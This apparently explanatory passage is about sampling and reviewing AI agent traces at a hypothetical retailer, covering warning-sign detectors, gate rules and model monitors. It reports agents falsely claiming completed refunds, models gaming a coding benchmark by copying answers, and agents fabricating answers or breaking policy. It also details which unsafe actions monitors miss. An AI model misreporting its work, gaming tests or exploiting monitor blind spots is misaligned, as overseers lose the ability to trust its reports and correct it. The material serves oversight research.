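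IAASA permits auditors to treat an error as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after further work has made them highly certain. By that standard, Tarnbrook could not dismiss the single fault in A as a fluke without further work. IAASA also suggests a more useful response: look for a feature that the errors share and examine every item that has it. If the faulty ticket note came from a misread table of guarantee periods, software could list all the runs in which an agent opened that table.

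### Calls, runs, agents and customers

So far the reviewers have sampled runs. They could also sample single tool calls, agents or customers, and the choice affects what they see and what their percentages mean.

A sample of calls over-represents long runs. If software selects each call with a small probability *f*, a run with *k* calls has about a *k* × *f* chance of having at least one selected. Suppose that 90% of Tarnbrook's runs have 5 calls and 10% have 45. The long runs then contain half of all calls. If 1% of short runs and 5% of long runs are faulty, the true rate is 1.4%, but reviewers who sampled calls and judged the runs they came from would report 3%. They can correct this by giving each result a weight of 1/*k*. Anthropic's sample of tool calls also over-represented long runs, but Anthropic couldn't make this correction because it couldn't join separate calls into runs.

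Such differences in length also occur between agents that do the same work. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared seven harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage its work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot harness averaged 38 requests to the model per task, while the other six averaged between 9 and 15. All seven performed the same 274 general tasks, so Nanobot accounted for one-seventh of the runs but would have supplied about 35% of a random sample of requests.

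| Unit drawn | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Estimating how many calls are irreversible, or how many fail | Favours long runs and hides the context |
| Run | Judging whether an agent handled a task properly | Separates runs that belong together |
| Agent | Comparing agents, or checking a new one | Says little about rare tasks |
| Customer | Finding harm spread over several runs | Needs a reliable way of linking runs to people |

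A uniform 1% sample of runs would include only about two from a new agent that made 200 runs in the week. Tarnbrook could check new agents more thoroughly by drawing at least 20 runs from each. Sampling customers instead of runs suits cases like the account takeover in the previous section, which happened through three separate tickets. Customers who write in frequently have more runs, so a sample of runs over-represents them, just as a sample of calls over-represents long runs.

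Reading several runs about the same customer gives less information per run, because faults tend to cluster within a customer's runs. If reviewers read *m* runs for each customer, and faults in those runs have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the estimated fault rate grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten runs from each of 60 customers and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 600 runs give an estimate about as precise as 316 runs drawn independently.

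Sometimes one judgement covers many records. In Koomullil's data, the single word "Education" is the stated purpose of 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion, and a reader only has to classify it once. If Tarnbrook's agents send the same standard reply to 300 customers, a reviewer can check its wording once, but has to read the runs to judge whether each customer should have received it.

### The comparison with financial auditing

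Auditors have long followed written rules for drawing conclusions about all of a company's transactions from a sample. Like Tarnbrook, they have to deal with a few very important items and many minor ones.

The US standard requires auditors to examine an item individually if they can't justify the risk of leaving its selection to chance, for instance because an error in it could alone exceed the amount they can tolerate. They sample the other items, scale up the errors they find, and add the errors from the items they examined individually. For example, an auditor who checks every twentieth item in the sampled group and finds overstatements of $3,000 would estimate overstatements of $60,000 for the whole group. Tarnbrook applies the same principle to stratum D, giving every run it reads a weight of 1.

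Auditors can also sample units of money instead of transactions. Suppose 400 of Tarnbrook's C runs are refunds worth €16,000 in total. A reviewer lists the refunds in sequence, picks a random starting point among the first 400 euros, and selects every 400th euro and the refund it belongs to. This gives 40 selections. The €38 refund for the kettle has a 9.5% chance of selection, and any refund of €400 or more is certain to be included. The method concentrates reviewing on large payments without the need to set boundaries between strata.

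Under the Irish standard, an auditor who can't examine a selected item or find a suitable alternative must treat the item as an error. This discourages people from discarding documents that would reveal errors. But if Tarnbrook applied the rule to ticket notes, one lost trace in A would add 500 faults to the estimate, so it would be better to report the result with and without the lost trace.

An appendix to the US standard connects the sample to the other checks through the audit risk model:

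AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the risk the auditor will accept that a serious misstatement goes undetected. IR, or inherent risk, is how susceptible the accounts are to such a misstatement. CR is the risk that the company's controls miss it, AP is the risk that the auditor's broader checks miss it, and TD is the risk that the tests of individual items miss it. In one of the PCAOB's examples, AR is 5%, IR is 100%, CR is 50% and AP is 30%. The auditor can then accept a TD of 0.05/(1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%.

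At Tarnbrook, those figures could describe a stratum D in which approvers miss half of all serious faults and automatic alerts miss 30% of the faults that approvers miss. If D contains one serious fault, reviewers who read 67 of its 100 runs have a 33% chance of not reading the faulty one. Without the alerts, TD would have to be 10%, so reviewers would have to read 90 runs. Under the model, a company therefore has a reason to read fewer runs when its other checks are good.

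But the model assumes that the risk of misreading an examined item is negligible. Tarnbrook's reviewers recognise only 60% of faults in administrator traces, so even if they read all 100, they have a 40% chance of missing the fault. Multiplying the risks also requires the checks to fail independently. If an agent deletes the wrong files and the server reports success, the alert, the approver and the reviewer may all miss the fault for the same reason. The combined risk could then be much higher than the formula gives.

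The comparison with auditing is also weak where it relies on amounts of money. An invoice recorded at €1,000 can't be overstated by more than €1,000, so auditors looking for overstatements know where the largest ones could be. A run has no recorded value that limits its harm. Sampling runs by the euros they moved would never select the replies in which Cursor's support bot invented a login policy, because those replies moved no money.

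Agents can also change more abruptly than most accounting procedures do. If Tarnbrook updates its support agent on Wednesday, that week's records include runs from two versions. An average for the whole week could hide a fault that began with the update, so reviewers should treat the versions as separate groups even when the tools and permissions are the same.

### A stratified sample of agent traces

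*Harness-Bench* contains one of the more carefully documented samples of agent traces. Yao and colleagues tested the seven harnesses with ten models on 300 simulated work tasks, which produced 20,454 runs. Automatic checks scored the finished work from 0 to 1, and runs that passed every check received full credit. To learn why runs failed, the researchers chose 6,864 traces to examine.

For the general tasks, the researchers took 80 runs from each of the 70 combinations of model and harness. Twenty had received full credit. The other 60 came from three groups: runs that scored zero, runs that scored above zero but below 0.8, and runs that scored at least 0.8 but fell short of full credit. Each of these groups initially had 20 places, and any it could not fill went to whichever of the other two had the most runs left. Within each group, the researchers gave every type of task at least two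 places where possible and divided the rest in proportion to the number of runs available. They sampled 588 runs on tasks involving images and other media in a similar way.

Yao and colleagues then added 620 successful runs as comparisons for particular failures, and 56 to cover tasks and strata that the sample had missed. These additions help explain individual cases but would distort the error rates, so they left them out of those calculations. Each record states why the run was included, which stratum it came from and its inclusion probability. Tarnbrook could record the same three details for every trace it reads, including those a reviewer opened because they looked suspicious.

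The published percentages are unweighted and, according to the paper, describe the sample, not all the runs. The difference may be small for the general tasks as a whole. Full-credit runs make up 25% of the sample and 26% of the population, and runs that scored from 0.8 up to full credit make up about 25% of both. Weighting matters more when comparing combinations. GLM-5.3 with OpenCode received full credit on 98 of the 274 tasks, so on average 20% of those runs entered the sample. Qwen3.8-27B with Nanobot received full credit on only 47, so on average 43% of those runs did. To compare fairly how often the two make a given error, a reader would need the weights, which can be calculated from the inclusion probabilities.

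Including successful runs also proved worthwhile. Of the 1,400 full-credit runs in the general sample, 403 contained at least one error, often a failed tool call that the agent later corrected. Researchers who read only the failed runs would have missed these errors.

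## Choosing traces by warning signs

Many of the errors that Yao and colleagues found in successful runs were failed tool calls, which software can detect without anyone reading the trace. A failed call is one kind of signal, a feature that takes little computation to find and suggests that the trace is worth reading.

Signals describe how the agent's work went, regardless of how much was at stake. Tarnbrook's strata, by contrast, classify runs only by what the agent could change and whom it could affect.

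| | Nothing unusual in the trace | Warning sign in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Stratum A (ticket notes) | The agent finds a ticket and adds a note | The agent searches for the same ticket nine times, then adds a note |
| Stratum C (messages or money to customers) | The kettle refund | The saucepan refund, where the last tool call timed out |

Tarnbrook can combine strata and signals by first setting the number of readings for each stratum, then using signals to choose some of the runs within it. Signals give a reviewer a reason to read the saucepan run before the kettle run, which strata alone would not. But a reviewer who used only signals might read about the nine searches and skip a €400 refund that went smoothly.

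### Signals and the rules that detect them

*Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) divides warning signs into three groups based on whether they appear in the conversation, the agent's actions (execution), or the systems around the agent (environment). Its detectors use fixed rules and never call a language model, so a company can afford to run them on every trace. Plano's *Signals* gives exact thresholds for a version of these detectors built into Plano, a gateway that handles traffic between applications and models.

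| Group | Signal | Rule that detects it | Example at Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Misalignment | The user corrects the agent, asks what it means or rephrases a recent message | "No, the other kettle" |
| Conversation | Stagnation | The agent's replies are nearly identical, or the conversation runs far longer than usual | The agent asks for the order number four times |
| Conversation | Disengagement | The user complains, gives up or asks for a person | "Get me a human" |
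| Conversation | Satisfaction | The user gives thanks or confirms that the problem is solved | "That worked, thanks" |
| Execution | Failure | A call has invalid arguments, names a tool that doesn't exist or returns an empty result | The agent looks up an order with a digit missing |
| Execution | Loop | The agent calls one tool at least three times, or alternates between tools for at least three cycles | The agent repeats the failed look-up |
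| Environment | Exhaustion | A call times out or meets a server error or usage limit, or the model runs out of space for text | The ticketing system doesn't respond |

Some of these rules also flag good work. If an infrastructure agent checks the free disk space on ten servers, it calls the same tool ten times with different arguments, which Plano counts as a loop. That rule might flag most runs in stratum D.

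Other rules don't apply to every agent. Tarnbrook's infrastructure agents respond to alerts, so their traces contain no customer complaints or thanks. Plano's phrase lists are mainly in English, so they would probably miss complaints from many of Tarnbrook's Spanish customers.

Chen and colleagues use the environment signals only to diagnose technical problems, because a timeout is weak evidence of the quality of the agent's decisions. That makes sense for improving the agent, but not for finding harm. The timeout in the saucepan run, for example, could lead to a second refund. Tarnbrook's reviewers should therefore include timeouts that follow a payment.

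Chen and colleagues also stress that signals aren't quality scores. Plano nevertheless combines them into a score from 0 to 100, which starts at 50, rises when users express satisfaction and falls when the other signals appear. Its documentation includes a short conversation that scores 0, in which the user demands to speak to a human. A customer could become just as angry because an agent correctly refused a refund. The score may help a manager decide what to read first, but the manager shouldn't use it to judge how well an agent works.

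### A test on customer-service runs

Chen and colleagues at the cloud-computing company DigitalOcean published a test of their signals in April 2026. They used traces from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers played by a language model. They drew 100 traces at random, 100 with a filter that required at least ten user messages, and 100 with a score that combined the conversation and execution signals.

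They then shuffled the 300 traces and gave them to three annotators, who didn't know how each had entered the sample. A trace counted as informative if at least two annotators thought it contained enough evidence for a developer to form a plausible idea about how to improve the agent.

| Share of informative traces | Signals | Length filter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 traces | 82% | 74% | 54% |
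| Failed runs | 96.2% of 52 | 84.3% of 70 | 75.7% of 37 |
| Successful runs | 66.7% of 48 | 50.0% of 30 | 41.3% of 63 |
| After adjusting for the share of failures | 77.6% | 62.7% | 54.0% |

The signals clearly did better than random selection, but their advantage over the length filter wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.232). If the two methods were equally good, samples of this size would differ by at least eight points about 23% of the time. A company that already reads its longest conversations therefore can't be sure from this result that signals would do better.

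Failed runs are usually informative, so a method can get a high score simply by finding failures. The length filter got much of its score this way, since 70 of its 100 traces were failures. Successful runs therefore show more about what signals add. τ-bench counts a run as successful if the final database is correct and the agent has given the user all the required information. Among these runs, 66.7% of the traces chosen by signals were informative, compared with 41.3% of those chosen at random. The informative ones included runs in which the agent broke a policy or used its tools inefficiently but still completed the task.

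The last row of the table applies each method's two rates to the random sample's mix of 37% failures and 63% successes. With this mix, signals keep most of their advantage over random selection, while the length filter loses more than half of its advantage. But the gap between signals and the length filter among successful runs wasn't significant, partly because the filter selected only 30 of those runs.

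At these rates, developers who want 50 informative traces would have to read about 61 chosen by signals or 93 chosen at random. On the airline tasks, at least 86% of the traces chosen by each of the three methods were informative. On the retail tasks, which are closer to Tarnbrook's business, the figures were 78% for signals, 66% for the length filter and 35% for random selection. The benefit for Tarnbrook is hard to predict because real customers may behave differently from simulated ones, and its agents presumably fail far less than 37% of the time.

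### Informative and harmful runs

The annotators judged whether a trace would help a developer, not whether the agent had harmed anyone. An unusually good run could also count as informative, but only two of the 82 informative traces chosen using signals counted mainly as examples of success.

Many informative faults are harmless. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks whether agents follow the procedures in their instructions. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 128 of the 140 traces from the same model, the agent broke a rule by writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Developers may want to correct this, but most customers would never notice.

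A harmful run can also be uninformative. Suppose a Tarnbrook employee enters the wrong bank details in a customer's record, and an agent then sends the customer's refund to a stranger. The customer doesn't have her money, but developers can learn little from the trace about how to improve the agent, because it followed its instructions and used the only details it had.

So the 82% doesn't mean that four out of five flagged runs did damage. The study also doesn't measure what share of all harmful runs the signals would catch. To find that out, Tarnbrook would have to judge harm separately in both flagged and unflagged runs.

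### Gate rules

A gate rule is a fixed rule for choosing which actions get a slower, more careful check. It usually applies before the agent acts, so the check can still prevent harm. The same rule can select stored traces for later review.

Some gate rules depend on a single action. Tarnbrook might have a model review every refund above €50, every command that deletes data and every email to more than ten people. These rules require the full arguments of the call.

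A sequence rule applies when the current action and an earlier one in the same run both meet certain conditions. For example, reading customer records and emailing an attachment to a supplier are each routine, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be sending customers' details outside the company. Tarnbrook could have a model reviewer check the email in such cases. The rule would miss the same combination spread over two tickets unless the software linked runs that concern the same customer.

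Some gates block actions instead of sending them for review. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policies into such gates. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the gates made the agent more consistent. Its rate of succeeding five times in a row rose from 51% to 67% of its single-attempt success rate. On the retail tasks, success fell slightly, but not significantly. On another benchmark, where legitimate work can have the same structure as an attack, the gates reduced success on legitimate tasks by up to 76 percentage points.

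Blocking therefore makes sense when the policy sets a clear rule, such as "no refunds above €50 without approval". If a harmful call and a legitimate one look the same, the gate should send both to a reviewer who can examine the rest of the run.

Fixed rules can also determine when a model reviewer should involve a person. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, sends a run to a human if model reviewers reach materially different conclusions, if their confidence is too low, or if an unusual event has an unclear effect on safety. The human receives the disputed part of the trace, the relevant policy, and the state of the system before and after the action. At Tarnbrook, seeing both states would save the reviewer from looking up whether the agent's change took effect.

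### Checking every action or only some

Gates save money because the model reviewer reads fewer actions, but the reviewer misses any harm in the actions it skips. Zhang, Yang and Xu measured both effects in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (October 2026). They replayed recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office tasks, and kept 303 on which an automatic check and a language model agreed about whether the agent had done something unsafe. They reserved 149 of these (81 unsafe and 68 safe) for the final test.

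For each action that passed through the gate, a model reviewer read the recent steps, the task and descriptions of the rules that had selected the action. It labeled the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flagged the whole run.

The gate began with a single rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out. Over five rounds, a language model rewrote both the gate rules and the reviewer's instructions after seeing examples of missed and wrongly flagged runs. The researchers accepted a revision only if it increased this score:

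*J* = recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × *C*/*C*₀

Here *C* is the average number of tokens the reviews use per run, and *C*₀ is its starting value. Halving the original token use was therefore worth as much as gaining five percentage points of recall.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
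| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate flagged 59 of the 81 unsafe runs, compared with 66 when the model reviewed every action. But it needed 71% fewer reviews and wrongly flagged four safe runs instead of eight.

The untuned gate sent most actions to the reviewer but caught only 30 unsafe runs, so the actions it skipped are unlikely to be the only reason for the poor result. Tuning changed both the rules and the reviewer's instructions, which had been very general, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better rules.

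The tuned gate's low false-positive rate may also be partly luck. On a separate validation set, it wrongly flagged eight of 33 safe runs (24.2%), twice as many as the untuned gate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to safe runs that repeatedly drew suspicious verdicts. Across both sets, the tuned gate wrongly flagged 12 of 101 safe runs, about 12%. Its recall also fell from 95.0% on the runs used for tuning to 72.8% on the test, so some of the tuning evidently didn't carry over to new tasks.

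The tuned gate missed ten unsafe runs that the model caught when it reviewed everything. In five of these, the gate never selected the action that had led to detection:

- In two runs, the action was a software upgrade or a call from a Python program that didn't match any of the gate's keywords.
- In one, it was a final report, which no rule covered.
- In two, it was a click in a web browser. The trace identified the button only by a number, so the gate couldn't tell what the agent had clicked.

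In the other five runs, the gate selected the relevant actions, but the reviewer judged them too mildly to flag the run. Better gate rules alone wouldn't have fixed this. The two clicks needed a better record of what the agent did. The tuned gate also caught three unsafe runs that the full review missed, so the overall difference is seven runs.

Zhang and colleagues counted a trace as flagged whenever the model's provider refused to process it because of its content, so some detections didn't come from the reviewer's judgement. Fourteen of the tuned gate's 59 detections depended only on a refusal. If refusals hadn't counted, the gate's recall could have been as low as 55.6%, and the full review's as low as 64.2%. A company can treat a refusal as a reason to call in a person, but another model or a later version may not refuse the same traces.

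If Tarnbrook's runs were about as long as these, checking every action in its 1,000 C and D runs would take 8,150 model reviews a week, compared with 2,330 with the tuned gate. The full check would be reasonable there because a missed fault could cost thousands of euros. For the 59,000 A and B runs, the full check would take about 480,000 reviews, so a gate makes more sense. More than half of the test runs were unsafe, far more than Tarnbrook would expect, so its flags would probably be right much less often than those in the test.

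### Faults that look normal

Suppose Tarnbrook refunds damaged goods only if the customer reports the damage within 30 days. A customer writes about a dented toaster that arrived 43 days ago. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the order, refunds €35, emails her and closes the ticket. She thanks the agent. The refund breaks the policy, but the run has the same steps as the kettle run, costs about the same and logs no errors.

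User complaints wouldn't reveal this fault, because the customer got what she wanted. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found similar cases on τ-bench. Among GPT-5's airline runs that received full marks, a model reviewer flagged 32 for breaking procedure, and closer analysis confirmed 30. In some, the agent offered compensation that the policy didn't allow, which customers would probably not report.

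Customers may also not complain because they don't know anything is wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies runs in which the agent reports success but the database shows that it didn't complete the task. If a Tarnbrook agent tells a customer that it has changed her delivery address when it hasn't, she will probably find out only when the parcel goes missing. By then, it is too late for a reviewer to correct the address.

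**Unusual length.** Reviewers often look for runs that took a long time or used many tool calls, but an agent can save time by skipping a necessary check. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) found that several models had raised their scores on a coding benchmark by copying existing answers. After the maintainers removed access to the answers, one model's running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. The runs with copied answers had been shorter, so a search for long runs would have missed them. A search for unusually short runs might have found them, but neither search would find the toaster refund.

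**Anomaly scores** measure how much a run differs from others, so they work poorly when the fault is common. In the earlier example, agents misread a table of guarantee periods. If every support agent misreads it in the same way, an agent that read it correctly would get a higher anomaly score than the rest.

Zhong and colleagues' own tool, Hodoscope, compares groups of runs, such as those by different models, and highlights actions that are much more common in one group. In three tests on coding tasks, it took an average of four actions or fewer to reach the first confirmed problem, while random selection took an average of between six and 91. A standard method for detecting outliers needed 87 actions in one of the tests, three times as many as random selection. They warn, however, that Hodoscope loses much of its advantage when a problem is equally common in every group, and that a problem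 in only a few runs may not stand out.

More sophisticated combinations of visible signs also miss many failures. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) trained programs to predict partway through a run whether a web agent would fail. When the programs were allowed to stop up to 20% of successful runs by mistake, they detected about 44% of failing runs on each of two benchmarks. A reviewer with the complete trace can see more steps than these programs could, but the extra steps don't help if they also look normal.

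### Why flagged traces can't give a fault rate

A fault rate has to include the faults in runs that nobody flagged. Suppose signals flag 120 of Tarnbrook's 900 C runs in a week, and reviewers read all 120 and find five faults. The fault rate among flagged runs is 4.2%. If the other 780 runs contain no faults, the rate for the whole stratum is 0.6%, and if they contain 40, it is 5%. The reviewers would get the same results in both cases. Weighting can't correct this, because the unflagged runs had no chance of selection.

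Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, provide a large example. They scored more than 31,000 agent runs with simple rules, adding 2.2 points for each change to a file or other external item, 1.6 for each error, and three whenever the agent changed something while it seemed uncertain. A score of 65 or more put a run in the high-risk group. A language model then labelled runs as faulty if, for example, the agent had ignored errors or acted on weak evidence. These are the results for runs that completed their tasks:

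| Risk score | Runs | Labelled faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,904 | 1,765 | 92.7% |
| Medium or low | 29,231 | 1,139 | 3.9% |
| All | 31,135 | 2,904 | 9.3% |

The score was good at finding faulty runs, but 39% of the faults were outside the high-risk group. Applying the high-risk group's fault rate to all runs would overestimate the overall rate by a factor of ten. The exact figures are uncertain because the labelling model knew each run's risk group, which may have made it more likely to call high-risk runs faulty.

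The number of flags is also a poor guide to whether an agent is improving. Suppose Tarnbrook updates its support agent and the number of flagged C runs falls from 120 to 60. The agent may be making fewer mistakes, or it may have started guessing instead of retrying failed look-ups, which would remove a warning sign and probably add faults.

### Keeping a random share

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, recommend including some random traces in every batch, so that reviewers may find faults that their current signals miss. Tarnbrook can do this by using 120 of its 250 readings in stratum C on the flagged runs and drawing the other 130 at random from the 780 unflagged runs. Each fault found in the random part then counts as six, because reviewers read one unflagged run in six.

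If the stratum contains nine faults, five of them in flagged runs, and reviewers recognise every fault they read, they will find an average of 5.7 a week under this plan. With a random sample of 250 from the whole stratum, they would find an average of 2.5. The plan's estimate is also correct on average, although in nearly half of weeks the random part would contain none of the four unflagged faults.

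The random part also shows how well the signals work. If over ten weeks reviewers find 50 faults among the flagged runs and seven among the random ones, those seven represent about 42 faults. The signals would then catch about 50 of 92 faults, or 54%. Without the random part, Tarnbrook could not estimate how many faults it had missed.

Reading 130 unflagged C runs is reasonable, even though it finds less than one fault a week. By the earlier estimates, where finding a fault in C saves €500 and reviewers recognise 80% of faults, reading a flagged C run is worth about €17 and an unflagged one about €2. But Tarnbrook has already read all the flagged C runs, and €2 is still five times the value of an average reading in B. Random readings would be harder to justify in a week when signals flagged 400 C runs, because each would replace a flagged one. Tarnbrook should still reserve some readings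 for the unflagged runs that week, perhaps 50, and accept a less precise estimate.

In stratum A, signals might flag thousands of ticket notes, but reviewers can read only 100. Each fault they find already counts as 500 in the estimate, so spending half the readings on flagged runs would make the estimate for the other runs even less precise. Tarnbrook should keep choosing all 100 at random and use software to count the flags. If one kind of failure suddenly became common, the developers could read a few examples.

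Husain and Shankar suggest exploring broadly at first and relying more on signals as reviewers learn which faults occur. They also warn that a classifier favours the problems it can already detect. If Tarnbrook wrote new rules only from faults that its old rules had flagged, its reviewers would become better at finding the same kinds of fault and might never see other kinds.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) also recommends combining automatic alerts for unusual sequences of calls and repeated failures, regular manual samples read by experts in the field, and a way for users to report problems. At Tarnbrook, the manual sample is the most likely of these to find the toaster refund. The company can then write a rule that compares the delivery date with the date of the complaint, and run it on every refund it still has on record.

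## What tool calls show about actions and their effects

The rule for late refunds works because Tarnbrook's traces contain the delivery date, the complaint date and the refund. Tool calls are good evidence for questions like this because a complete record shows which tool the agent called, with which arguments, from which account and in what order, and what the tool returned. In the kettle run, a reviewer can confirm that the agent looked up the order before paying and that it requested €38 rather than €380.

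Tool calls are also better evidence than the agent's own report of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* analysed 5,826 simulated airline and retail runs. In 601 of them, about one in ten, the agent claimed to have completed the task, but the final database was wrong. In one example, an airline agent told the customer it had refunded $686, but the database contained no refund. The same happened in only 15 of 4,050 runs on telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. The customer's ability to check may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

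A reviewer can often catch a false claim by comparing the agent's closing message with its list of tool calls. If the agent says it issued a refund but never called the refund tool, the claim is false. If it did call the tool, the reviewer still needs to check whether the call worked.

### Call, result and effect

The result of a call is the other program's reply, and the effect is the change that actually follows. The kettle run contains these examples:

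| Call | Reported result | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refund €38 | The payment program accepts the request | €38 reaches the customer's bank account |
| Send the reply | The mail server accepts the message | The reply reaches her inbox |
| Close the ticket | The ticketing system saves the change | The ticket stays closed |

The trace contains only the first two columns. The intended effect usually follows, but the bank may reject the payment or a spam filter may delete the email.

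*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes four common ways in which an agent can end up with a wrong picture of what happened:

- **Timeout after dispatch.** The payment program issues a refund, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees an error.
- **Partial success.** The CRM system merges two customers' contact details but fails to merge their orders.
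- **Delayed visibility.** The agent corrects an address and reads it back at once, but the system still returns the old address.
- **Stale conflict.** The agent tries to close a ticket, but the call fails because a colleague has changed the ticket since the agent read it.

A tool call can take effect even if it returns an error. If a refund call times out and the agent repeats it, the trace will show one failed refund and one successful one, but the customer may have received both.

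A success message can be just as misleading. Suppose an agent uploads 12,000 corrected phone numbers to Tarnbrook's CRM system, which returns "accepted" and puts the job in a queue. An hour later the import fails because of a formatting error. The run has ended by then, so its trace contains the success message but not the failure.

Tools can also return wrong data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents with faulty tools and found that 6–26% of the affected runs ended with a confident, made-up answer. This happened when the agent accepted bad data the first time it saw it, before any retry that might have been a warning sign. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, recommends examining the agent, the tool and the code that connects them, because the fault may not be in the tool.

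### Effects outside the trace

Some calls work as intended but also start an automatic process. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform for IT tickets and other company processes, with more than 4,000 automatic business rules and 55 active workflows. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee, and both calls succeed. The employee now has more than three items, so a workflow lowers his security clearance by one level. This triggers another workflow, which takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than he now has. The agent's trace contains two success messages and no sign that the employee lost anything.

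*Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) calls such a chain a cascade and notes that one action can set off dozens of rules across several tables. Some of these rules work in the background and may act after the agent's run has ended, as with Tarnbrook's rule for emailing lapsed customers.

Gupta and colleagues also compared agents that saw only the tools' replies with agents that received a list of every database change. The list increased the task success rate by up to seven times. They did not test reviewers, but a reviewer who reads only the tools' replies also lacks this list of changes.

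In other cases, the trace doesn't even identify the action. An agent that works through a web browser may leave a record such as "click element 47", which on a CRM page could mean "save draft" or "delete customer". The tuned gate in the previous section missed two unsafe runs because of clicks like this. The recording software should save the button's text at the time of the click, because the page may have changed by the time anyone reviews the trace.

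A tool call that runs a script may not show what the script did. Suppose an infrastructure agent runs a file named `cleanup.sh` and receives the reply "done". If the agent wrote the file earlier in the run, the reviewer can read its contents in that earlier call. But if the file was already on the server, someone may have edited it since the agent ran it, so the software should store a copy of each script when the agent runs it.

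Work can also pass from one agent to another. Suppose a customer complains that Tarnbrook's parcel-tracking page is down, and the support agent asks an infrastructure agent to repair it. The support agent's trace contains a request and the reply "fixed". The server commands are in the other agent's trace, and a reviewer may not connect the two traces unless they share an identifier.

The reviewer also needs to know what information the agents exchanged. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined this with HarnessAudit, which checks complete runs against rules that the agents can't see. When several agents worked together, they scored 0.84 out of 1 for contacting only permitted agents, but 0.58 for sharing only permitted information. A log that recorded who contacted whom but not their messages would have missed most of these breaches.

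### When the same call can be permitted or forbidden

A reviewer may know exactly what a call did and still not know whether the agent was allowed to make it. Suppose Tarnbrook's agents prepare a price change in one step and publish it in another, using a tool whose only argument is the product number. Publishing is routine once a manager has approved the new price, but the identical call breaks company policy if the approval is still pending.

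The verdict is therefore a function *P*(*a*, *s*) of the call *a* and the state *s*, meaning the relevant facts at the time of the call. If *P*(*a*, *s*₁) is "permitted" and *P*(*a*, *s*₂) is "breach", a reviewer who sees only *a* has to give the same verdict in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. Even a skilled reviewer will make this mistake, because the call doesn't contain the facts that distinguish *s*₁ from *s*₂.

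Cong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRiskBench*, sort risks by where the decisive evidence appears. The examples below are from Tarnbrook.

| Level | Where the evidence appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Step output | In the content that one step returns | A tool returns customers' card numbers to a support agent |
| Action | In the call's arguments, recipient or content | An agent emails the customer list to a private address |
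| Trace | In a recognisable sequence of steps | An agent switches off an alarm, changes a server and switches the alarm on again |
| Workflow state | In facts that the reviewer has to put together from earlier steps and other records | An agent publishes a price that nobody has approved |

They classified the 5,036 risky cases in seven earlier safety benchmarks, and only 73 belonged to the last level. A reviewer could therefore do well on most of those benchmarks and still judge such cases poorly.

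To test this directly, they wrote 100 risky runs and paired each with a harmless run that ends with the same action. The pairs illustrate four reasons why the state can matter, with 25 for each. Facts that are harmless separately may become sensitive together, as when a form for a marketing partner combines customers' identities with their purchases. A message may be fine for one recipient but not for another. An action may need an approval that it doesn't have. The agent may also have drifted from its task, as when it is asked to change a shop's banner text and saves a settings form that also changes something else.

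In the main test, GPT-4o-mini caught 9 of the 100 violations when it saw only the policy and the final action with its full arguments. It caught 96 when it also received the user's request, the earlier steps and records such as approvals, and had to work out the state before judging. It wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless twins. Four other models showed a similar gap, catching 7–13% of violations from the action alone and 88–97% with the state. In 24 further runs, the breach was visible in the action itself, and GPT-4o-mini caught all 24 either way.

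The 9% partly reflects the study's design, because Cong and colleagues chose violations that look harmless in isolation. They note that the gap doesn't measure how common such violations are in real work. The 96% also depends on records that may lie outside the trace. If Tarnbrook's manager approves prices by phone, no person or model can reconstruct the approval from tool calls.

They conclude that reviewers need to reconstruct the state explicitly, not just have access to the earlier steps. In one comparison, a quick check that read all the earlier steps without working out the state left 92% of the state-dependent violations in place, while GuardAgent, a system that reasons about the whole run, left 39%. The quick check took only 31 milliseconds, so its poor result is weak evidence of how a careful reader would do with the same steps. But Tarnbrook could easily adopt the idea by having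 reviewers note the recipient, the approval, the content and the original request before they judge an action.

### An audit of a marketing agent

Cong and colleagues then applied their method to four weeks of work by a marketing agent at an unnamed e-commerce company. The agent read sales data and customer segments, wrote promotional copy, and transferred campaign drafts to a marketing platform. It did well by the usual measures, completing 92% of tasks with a violation rate of 8% when judged by outcomes.

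When the state was taken into account, the residual risk was 61%. Seeing the state raised the detection rate by 49 percentage points compared with seeing only the action. In a typical case, the agent transferred a draft to another company's platform, and the draft looked ordinary but contained internal pricing information.

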